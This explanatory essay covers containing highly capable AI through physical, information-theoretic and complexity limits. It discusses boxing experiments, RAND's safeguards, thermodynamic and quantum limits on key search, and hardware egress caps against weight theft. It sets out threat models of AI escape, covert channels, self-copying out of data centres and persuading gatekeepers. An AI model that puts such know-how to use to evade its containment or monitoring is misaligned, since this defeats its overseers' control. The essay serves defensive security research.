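# Containing highly capable AI with physical and mathematical limits

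## What does it mean to contain an AI with limits it cannot outthink?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its keepers have chosen. A contained system might answer questions on a screen but have no way to reach the internet, modify the machine it runs on or falsify its developers' tests. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes containment similarly, requiring that the AI not tamper with its surroundings without authorization and that testers be able to trust what they observe of it. Older writing also calls this "boxing" or "confinement".

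Interest in the subject comes mostly from worry about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

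One of two ways to contain such a system relies on overseers who watch it, anticipate its tricks and refuse its requests. They stay safe for as long as they can outthink it. The best-known example is the AI box experiment of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes how Yudkowsky played a superintelligence shut in a box and argued for release, while another person played the gatekeeper, whose only task was to keep it there. Yudkowsky often won, though the gatekeepers won some games too. A mixed record against one human gives little reason for confidence against something much cleverer.

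The other foundation is a fixed limit, a bound set by physics or mathematics that greater intelligence does not change. Suppose a steel door opens only with a twenty-digit number, each digit was chosen by rolling a ten-sided die, and the lock seizes permanently after three wrong tries. An intruder who has to guess has a 3 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of getting in. A great mathematician has the same chance as a child, because the digits contain no pattern to discover and each try tests only one possibility. The calculation does not cover other ways in, such as finding the number written down or breaking the hinges.

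### From the box to the fixed limit

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes two typical early proposals: an "oracle" that can only answer questions, and an AI cut off from the world entirely so that its makers can test it. Most people who wrote about such boxes doubted them. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Nobody can use, or even study, a system from which nothing comes out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) goes further, arguing that the theory of computation rules out strict containment in principle.

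Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, accepted much of this pessimism. They wanted to use containment to test AI systems until developers could give them safer goals, and did not expect it to be a permanent solution. They searched a public database for security flaws in common sandboxes, software that runs a program in a walled-off part of a computer. Every major product they checked had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more to come. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would stop a smarter-than-human intelligence.

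Later evidence supports that judgment. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system on which many sandboxes depend. The flaws were of the type that lets a program with few rights take over the whole machine, which is what a contained program would need. Defenders also benefit, since they get the patches. But if a sandbox's safety depends on who finds the next flaw first, a capable AI could still outthink it.

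The 2017 guidelines also include an early step toward fixed limits. For the strictest level of containment, Babcock and colleagues proposed communication protocols that provably prevent the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate a person, which would make the gatekeeper's strength of character matter much less. They called for research into how much information such a protocol could let through.

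*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its approach on fixed limits. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary, and that the defender needs harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. The practical part of the argument relies on the fact that checking a proof takes no ingenuity, while finding one may take a great deal because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker of about 300 lines of code whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. An overseer can therefore let an untrusted AI search for a proof that some action is safe, and accept or reject the result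 without following any of the AI's reasoning.

The weak point is the specification. A checker confirms that a program meets a written specification, but a person still has to write the right one. Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to formalize "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with narrower requirements, such as that nobody accesses a computer without valid credentials.

The idea that even a superintelligence has limits is now fairly common. Genewein and colleagues and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) both describe it, in nearly the same words, as neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The latter also separates limits on intelligence itself from limits specific to a particular kind of chip or algorithm. Limits of today's chips are not fixed, because a better design can remove them. An AI could also fall well short of omnipotence and still be able to do everything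 its keepers fear, so the existence of limits is of little use for containment until someone shows that they rule out some of what the keepers fear.

### RAND's hypothesis

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are both sensible and feasible. Their 2025 paper for RAND, an American policy research institute, is titled *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*. They start from earlier RAND work on limits that no superintelligence could overcome, and draw on limits from computational complexity and information theory, as well as limits on manipulating the physical world.

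They treat a superintelligence as one more attacker, extraordinarily capable but bounded, and describe the defence with the four components that security engineers already use. Primitives are the building blocks, grounded in mathematics or physics; for the steel door, the primitive is the unpredictability of a random number. Protocols define how primitives interact. One example is the three-try rule, and another would be a rule that two guards each hold ten of the twenty digits, so that an intruder who wins over one guard still has ten digits to guess. Practices are the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as where the guards store their digits and who steps in when one of them falls ill. The threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can do and has access to. It might assume that the intruder can use the keypad and talk to the guards but cannot reach the hinges,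 and the twenty digits would offer no protection if that last assumption were wrong.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that perfect containment may never exist, and hope for safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" an attack. Such safeguards would make some attacks fail and others take more time, computing power or energy. The longer an attack lasts, the more likely someone is to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people who protect a message from an AI eavesdropper, adding a layer of defence each time the AI's assumed powers grow. People are a weak point in any containment scheme, since an AI might persuade a guard to let it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that a failed attempt may give the attacker away.

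*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, doubts that the proposed safeguards would stop a superintelligence, because human attackers have already beaten them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers that were air-gapped, meaning they had no network connection to the outside world. Attackers have also manipulated people into giving away cryptographic keys. This is a strong objection to RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might be enough. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis about limits, because in these cases the attackers used a person or a device to get around the limit and did not break the underlying mathematics or physics. The essay's point about bandwidth is harder to answer. A cap on the data an AI can send may hold perfectly and still fail to protect anyone if the AI only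 needs to send a short message.

Speed is the other difficulty. RAND wants engineers to evaluate security decisions repeatedly, but according to the essay, this could take years, which is too long if AI capabilities rise quickly. Delay and exposure help defenders only if they can respond in the time gained. In *Planning and Preparedness*, an overview of its research on advanced AI, RAND itself still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

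### Source and target

The disagreement is partly about where to put the barrier. Containment at the source puts it around the AI, including the computer it runs on, the cables that leave the building, and the people who talk to it. Containment at the target protects whatever the AI might attack, such as a power grid or a missile silo. The box experiment concerned the source, while RAND's paper is mainly about the target, since its stated purpose is to protect critical and digital infrastructure in the United States. Barrett and Baum made an early version of this distinction. They used "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, and used "containment" more broadly to include measures that the rest of society takes.

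An attack can face barriers at both its source and its target. Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro propose safeguards at the source: the design AI would produce nothing without a proof of safety, and data-center chips would not run an uncertified AI. At the target, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would require proofs of their own.

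Containment at the source is less work, but every developer has to do it. A single careless or malicious developer, using a capable model that anyone can download, can leave the barrier out. Containment at the target would work against any AI, whoever ran it, which the essay on hardening describes as its great advantage. But according to the same essay, water supplies, food, power stations, biological laboratories and self-driving cars would all need protection, and hardening today's infrastructure might do nothing against a weapon based on science not yet discovered.

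Keepers at the source guard the model's weights above all. Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Tegmark puts the number of weights in a large language model at roughly a trillion. At one or two bytes each, they make a file of one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model.

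Unlike an escaped prisoner, an AI can stay where it was while a copy runs somewhere else. Genewein and colleagues note that the copy can include the system's memory as well as its code. Seeing the AI still running in its box doesn't tell its keepers whether other copies exist, and switching it off doesn't stop them. Much of containment is therefore about preventing copying. Another report from RAND deals with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a rival could use them to train a similar system even if the weights are secure.

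### Four grades of guarantee

Proposals for containment often describe quite different things as "guaranteed". It helps to sort the guarantees by what stands behind them.

| Grade | What stands behind it | Example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A mathematical proof | Three guesses at a random twenty-digit number succeed with a chance of three in 10<sup>20</sup> | Nothing, while its premises hold |
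| Physical law | Well-tested theory and long observation | No signal travels faster than light | A discovery in physics |
| Hardness assumption | Long failure to find a fast method | Ordinary computers cannot factor a sufficiently large number with feasible effort | A better method |
| Engineering fact | The quality of a device, program or procedure | The lock really does seize after the third wrong try | A flaw, wear or a careless person |

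Theorems and physical laws supply the fixed limits. A hardness assumption may describe one too, but nobody has proved that the problem in question is hard, and a superintelligence would excel at looking for a faster method. Genewein and colleagues already list, among recent AI results, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the effort needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Limits that rest on engineering facts are weaker against a cleverer attacker, who finds more flaws.

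Working safeguards combine limits of different grades, and an attacker only needs to break the weakest part. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that guarded against an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for fifteen years. A single guess at a random eight-digit code has a one in a hundred million chance of succeeding, but that mathematical limit gave no protection here because nobody had picked the digits at random.

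## Which limits bind any mind, however capable?

The limits that might bind any mind, however capable, are mostly old results from physics, communication theory and computer science. They include the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, limits on how fast and how densely matter can compute, the capacity of a noisy channel, the unpredictability of chaotic systems and the difficulty of some computations. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list but warn that such limits seldom settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Anyone designing a containment system therefore needs to know both how certain a limit is and how far it lies above what an AI would need.

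### Light, heat and matter

No signal travels faster than the speed of light in a vacuum, c = 299,792,458 metres per second. A message takes at least d/c to travel a distance d, so one sent along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet takes at least 67 milliseconds. Optical fibre already comes close to this limit, carrying light at about two-thirds of c.

A keeper can use the speed of light to check that a machine is nearby. Suppose she sends it a random number and the same number comes back within a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, and the signal had to go out and back, so whatever answered is within 150 metres. An AI in another city cannot fake the reply, because it would have to answer before the number reached it. The test does not rule out a second copy elsewhere.

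In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that reduction come free, so the surroundings must take up at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat per erased bit. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

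Chips in early 2025 were roughly three million times less energy-efficient than this bound allows, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers produces only one, so it erases at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten. The bound therefore allows at most about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, while the chips managed about 10<sup>13</sup>.

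The limits on speed and density are even further from current hardware. According to Bremermann's limit, a computer of mass m can process at most mc<sup>2</sup>/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds. This is because a quantum system with energy E needs a time of about h/E to change into a clearly different state, and the computer's total energy is mc<sup>2</sup>. For one kilogram, the limit is 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. A kilogram of 2025 hardware that draws a kilowatt performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, more than thirty orders of magnitude fewer.

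The physicist Jacob Bekenstein used the thermodynamics of black holes to derive a limit on how densely information can be stored. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. For a 100-gram drive that fits in a sphere of five centimetres' radius, the maximum is about 10<sup>41</sup> bits. A two-terabyte drive of that size holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, so the limit is so high that it will never stop an AI from storing something in practice.

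### The price of trying every key

Cryptography gives a clean case in which to see what these numbers forbid. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of random bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one works, and a 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Suppose that each trial erases a single bit. This is absurdly generous to the attacker, since a real trial takes thousands of operations. At 300 K the full search then costs

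3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> × 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> ≈ 10<sup>18</sup> joules.

The world uses about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules a day, so searching for a 128-bit key at Landauer's bound would take fourteen hours of the world's energy use. The bound therefore does not protect such a key, but the inefficiency of today's technology does. At 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule and one operation per key, the same search would consume more than 50,000 years of world energy use.

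Each extra bit doubles the work, so going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the energy needed by 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, to 3.3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10<sup>34</sup> joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for almost 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years, about two trillion times the present age of the universe.

A cleverer attacker would look for ways around the assumptions, such as computing at a lower temperature, where the energy bound is lower. Refrigeration on Earth gains nothing, because pumping the heat out uses as much energy as the lower temperature saves. Deep space, at 2.7 K, absorbs heat without refrigeration and reduces the energy needed by a factor of about 110, but that is far too little to make searching for a 256-bit key feasible.

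Reversible computing is a much more serious problem for the energy limit on key search. Landauer's bound applies to erasure, so it doesn't limit a computer that erases nothing. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 how to build any computation this way. The computer records every step, copies out the answer, then runs the process backwards until the record is blank. This method suits a key search because a machine can undo both the counting from one key to the next and the trial encryption, so the search has no fixed minimum energy. Reversible circuits today are small prototypes, and they waste less energy the more slowly they run, so a low-energy search would be slow, but this is only an engineering limitation of reversible machines.

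Even if energy is not a constraint, Bremermann's limit still caps computing speed, but the cap is so high that it rules out almost nothing. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the limit and testing one key per bit processed, would try all 2<sup>256</sup> keys in under two and a half minutes. Nobody expects to face such a machine, but even it would need about 5 × 10<sup>71</sup> years to try every 512-bit key, and the longer key would mean almost no extra work for the defender.

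Quantum search, which Lov Grover discovered in 1996, is the other way around the assumptions. A quantum computer can hold all N candidate keys at once, each with a number called an amplitude. The square of a key's amplitude is the chance of finding that key on measurement. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each step flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which raises the correct one by about 2/√N. After roughly (π/4)√N steps, a measurement almost certainly returns the right key. Searching for a 128-bit key then takes about 2<sup>64</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup> trials.

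| Method | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure per key, 300 K | 10<sup>18</sup> J, or 14 hours of world energy use | 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> J, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years of the Sun's output |
| One erasure per key, 2.7 K | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> J, or 8 minutes of world energy use | 3 × 10<sup>54</sup> J, or 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years of the Sun's output |
| Grover's search, one erasure per step, 300 K | 0.04 J | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> J, or 11 hours of world energy use |
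| Reversible search | No fixed minimum | No fixed minimum |

Four hundredths of a joule, enough to lift an apple a few centimetres, understates the energy Grover's method needs, because quantum computers need constant error correction, which erases many bits. The steps also have to run one after another. At one step per nanosecond, 2<sup>64</sup> steps take over 450 years, and a million quantum computers sharing the work finish only a thousand times sooner, in about half a year.

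Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that if the only way to learn about a key is to test it, a quantum computer needs on the order of the square root of the number of possible keys in tests to find the right one. Doubling the key length therefore permanently offsets the speedup from Grover's quantum search algorithm. The proof doesn't rule out a shortcut in a real cipher that makes testing unnecessary, and cryptographers mostly rely on assumptions that finding or using one is hard.

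### Noise and chaos

Shannon's channel capacity is much closer to everyday engineering. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a line with bandwidth B (the range of frequencies it passes, in hertz), signal power S and random noise of power N can carry at most

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

bits a second. Below C, suitable coding makes errors as rare as the sender likes. Above it, no code can. A telephone line that passes 3,000 hertz, with a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, carries just under 30,000 bits a second. Modern codes come within a small margin of capacity, so even a superintelligence would have very little left to gain from better coding.

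An AI could still raise the capacity of its channel by transmitting more loudly or over a wider band, because the theorem fixes the capacity C only for a given bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N. Capping only the power would be a bad mistake, since a billionth of a watt of received signal, against the thermal noise of a warm room, could in principle carry about 350 billion bits a second if the bandwidth were unlimited. Whoever contains the AI must also limit the bandwidth, with a filter or a slow clock that the AI cannot reach, and the guarantee then depends partly on how well that device works. The same formula limits how quickly stolen weights could leave a building.

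Chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system a small error δ<sub>0</sub> in the starting measurement grows exponentially, roughly as δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ measures how fast neighbouring histories separate. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, which happens after

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>).

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every hour, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten hours to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives weather as the standard example. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better instruments and computers can extend a forecast, but no instrument can reduce δ<sub>0</sub>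 below a minimum set by quantum uncertainty. In some systems, atomic-scale uncertainty grows to visible size surprisingly quickly.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They admit that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

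I would not lean on this limit in designing a gatekeeper's job, and neither should anyone else.

A manipulator seldom needs a long forecast, because it can say something, watch the reaction and adjust. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a maxim that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A cyclist cannot predict her wobbles a minute ahead, but she stays upright by correcting them as they happen. Chaos limits an AI most when it has to commit to a long plan without feedback, so chaos protects people better when the AI sees little of how they respond.

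### Ultimate limits and binding ones

Most of these limits are much too high to contain an AI. Forethought estimates how much AI's "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency, could grow. Better software might add twelve orders of magnitude, better chips about six, and more chips, powered by sunlight that reaches the Earth, about five. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more. These estimates are rough, but an AI could become extremely dangerous after a tiny part of that growth.

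A limit helps containment only if it is close to the level keepers want to enforce, and they usually have to create such a limit themselves, for example by restricting the AI's power supply. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> a second over thirty years. To hold an AI to that pace by relying only on Landauer's bound, keepers would have to restrict it to about 30 microwatts, and a reversible computer could still exceed that pace. If the AI runs on 2025 chips, restricting it to 100 watts has the same effect.

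The 100-watt version is practical, but it depends partly on engineering to ensure that the AI has no second source of energy and no way to replace its chips. It also caps the AI's operations without capping its ability, because better software gets more out of each operation. Judging by Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude, that improvement could be very large.

A narrow data line is a better candidate because it caps what the keeper cares about, the amount of data that gets out. A line clocked at 100 bits a second passes about one megabyte a day. The AI can't raise that amount with software, however clever, as long as the clock rate stays fixed and the AI has no other way out.

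Some less mathematical limits also bind close to human scale. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology allows, unless a simulation can replace it, and building things takes time, energy and materials. These constraints could slow an AI long before Bremermann's limit did.

### Does computational complexity hold an AI back?

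Complexity theory studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size. Problems in the class P have methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the size n, such as n<sup>2</sup>. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take far longer. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of answers to a group of yes-or-no questions meets every condition on a list. Each condition specifies answers to three of the questions and is met if at least one of them matches. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts for n questions, about 10<sup>30</sup> when n is 100. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that no method solves every such problem quickly.

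The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm's exponent grows as n log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm gives no new results for other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

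The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the proof's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theoretical effect was large, because the conjecture had stood for 27 years and a great many other hardness results depended on it.

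A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. It shows that the size of any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n table must grow faster than every fixed power of n. This limit is unconditional, so no future discovery can remove it. But it covers only circuits of that kind, and Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P versus NP remains far out of reach "for man or machine". Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that an expert's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the earlier result, then rose to 96% after this one.

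Some writers have argued that hardness of this sort, if P and NP do differ, would keep AI weak. The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the makers. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so no runaway would follow. In Gwern's reconstruction of the general argument, most tasks that matter are in hard classes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more from them, and changes little in the long run.

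Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while real problems are often easier and a good approximation is enough. The travelling salesman problem is hard in theory, yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, so two agents whose running times grow at the same rate can still differ a thousandfold in speed. And when agents compete, a small edge in ability can bring a large gain. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots could defeat humanity with better rules of thumb than ours, without being able to solve arbitrary NP problems.

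Gwern has the stronger argument. Generalized versions of chess and Go are computationally hard too, yet machines have long beaten every human at both games. Complexity theory doesn't establish Naam's square law, though the law might still describe AI design correctly. His calculation also holds computing power fixed, while an AI might acquire more.

Computational hardness can still be useful for containment, because the defender picks the problem. Gwern mentions a sorting method that is usually fast but that an adversary can slow down badly by choosing its input. A defender can likewise choose the hardest puzzles available. But the defender needs a way to produce puzzles that are hard nearly every time, and P ≠ NP would not supply one. It would guarantee only that every fast method fails on some inputs. It would not identify those inputs, and they could be as rare as one in a trillion.

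### What if the physics is wrong?

Everything physical in this account depends on current physics being right where it matters. A superintelligence might discover an unknown effect and use it to send a signal or perform a computation that the designers thought impossible. People cannot rule this out and are poorly placed to estimate how likely it is. Even the idea that an ordinary computer could simulate any physical process is a conjecture. Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted but mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

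The usual reply is to state the guarantee relative to a physical model. The claim "nothing can get out" becomes "if these laws hold at these energies and distances, and this filter passes no more than 3,000 hertz, at most 30,000 bits a second leave by this line". The deduction is then a theorem with explicit physical premises that experimenters can test. Heninger and Johnson make the related point that a theory deserves trust only in the regimes where people have tested it. This is fairly good news for containment, because computers operate at ordinary temperatures and modest energies, where physicists have tested these laws extremely thoroughly. Past revolutions in physics, such as relativity, also left the older theories nearly intact where they already worked.

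The reply exposes the risk but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't address known physics that the designers forgot to include in the model. For example, anyone calculating in 1990 how much work it takes to find a key would have assumed one trial per candidate, although the quantum mechanics behind Grover's faster search method was already more than sixty years old.

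## Can limiting the data that leaves stop an AI from being copied out?

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a computer or data center in a given time. It can protect an AI's weights because they are enormous, while the outputs people want, such as an answer, a program or a proof, are usually small. A limit high enough to let these outputs through may still make copying out the weights far too slow to be practical.

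If the weights amount to S bits and the outgoing line carries at most R bits a second, copying them out takes at least S/R seconds. In t seconds the line can deliver at most 2<sup>Rt</sup> different messages, and a receiver with no other information about the weights can turn each message into only one file. The weights could be any of 2<sup>S</sup> files. If Rt is less than S, there are more possible files than messages, so no message can produce some of the files. This limit holds for any method of copying, so encrypting the file, disguising it as ordinary traffic or splitting it up doesn't shorten the minimum time.

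S is the smallest number of bits that would give the receiver a working copy. It is less than the size of the file on disk because the weights can be compressed, perhaps to about one bit per weight. R is the combined capacity of all the ways out. If ten data centers hold the same weights and each has a line of one megabit (a million bits) a second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, so R is ten megabits a second.

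### How much has to leave anyway?

A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters stored at one byte each takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Copying the weights out over a 1 Mbit/s line would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If they were compressed to one bit per parameter, it would take about 11.6 days.

| Line | Full weights | Squeezed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
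| 16 Mbit/s | 5.8 days | 17 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 11.6 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 116 days |
| 100 bit/s | 2,500 years | 320 years |

Operators can't freely choose the limits in the lower rows, even though those limits look very safe. Suppose the model serves the public and writes a million tokens a second. A token is a word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. Sixteen bits are enough to pick one token out of 65,536, so the service needs 16 Mbit/s. With any lower limit, the service would have to turn customers away, but at 16 Mbit/s the compressed weights could be copied out in about 17 hours.

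How well a limit on outgoing data protects a model depends on the model's size relative to the output that must leave. A busy service is harder to protect than a quiet one with the same model. If a company's traffic grows tenfold while its model doubles in size, the minimum time needed to steal the model falls to a fifth of what it was.

A thief who filled the whole line for 17 hours would also stop the service, and customers would complain within minutes. Using 1% of the line would be much less noticeable, but the theft would take 72 days, and the defenders might detect it in that time.

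### A slow transmitter

A limit set only in software gives little protection against an AI that might take over the machine that holds the setting. A hardware cap can be as simple as a slow transmitter. For example, a box between the AI's computers and the outside world could read each bit the AI's side offers and send a fresh copy on its own clock, which ticks 115,200 times a second, a common speed for older serial cables. At that speed, sending the compressed weights would take 100 days.

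The fresh copy matters because, if the AI's own pulses went straight out, it might vary their timing or strength to create a covert channel, an unintended path for information to leave. Incoming data can use a separate, much faster line. If that line is an optical fibre with a light source only at its outer end, nothing can go out through it.

The rule that a copy takes at least S/R seconds is a theorem, but the value of R is an engineering fact that depends on the box working as designed and on there being no forgotten second cable. Relying on the box is still much better than relying on the security of a whole operating system, because inspectors can examine one simple box thoroughly.

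### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft rulebook for AI companies, includes such a cap. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at that level could plausibly withstand the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The attacker described in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared as a paper in May.

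In this design, the company's researchers work on an air-gapped outer network, and the weight enclaves sit inside it. Each enclave holds the weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, fine-tuning, research into the model's inner workings, and inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). Each enclave occupies a single site, has no direct network link to any other enclave, and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware caps the rate of all outgoing data, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media.

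Thiergart and colleagues also require monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic, but they treat the physical cap as the measure that still works if the others fail. They don't specify a rate, and their draft lists the thresholds among its open questions. The right rate depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. The draft also states that the approach assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

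The intended use helps make the assumption true. The draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its best model internally. Without customers to serve, the company doesn't need to send out the million tokens a second. A large staff of AI researchers would still write a great deal, so the draft suggests ways to save bandwidth. The company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or send out only a summary of many results. It can also strip out the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it answers. If that reasoning makes up nine tenths of the tokens, removing it cuts the required bandwidth tenfold. The draft also suggests that the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

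Limiting outgoing data hinders training across several sites most, because the sites have to exchange gradients. These are corrections to the weights, and a full set is about as large as the weights themselves. For a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, a single exchange over a 1 Mbit/s line takes 93 days, and training needs many exchanges. According to the draft, such training may be infeasible. Its one alternative, which is speculative, is to carry the corrections between sites on drives once a day.

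In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier proposed using the same obstacle to help inspectors confirm that a data center was not taking part in a forbidden training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, which could carry the tokens of a chat service but not gradients. They judged that engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the company's code. This is encouraging for weight enclaves, which would use much the same device.

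The draft standard treats a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat that defences against foreign spies largely cover, but it leaves measures specific to such an AI to a later version. A hardware cap limits outgoing data regardless of who sends it, so it should work against an AI too. It is less clear that software signing would, because an attacker might chain together operations that are each harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips lack protection against this.

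### Egress limits at Anthropic

Anthropic began using egress limits in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections than before. In its announcement, Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and singled them out among more than 100 security controls as unusually specific to protecting weights. In the accompanying technical report, it described them as experimental and said that setting them had also improved its ability to detect attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

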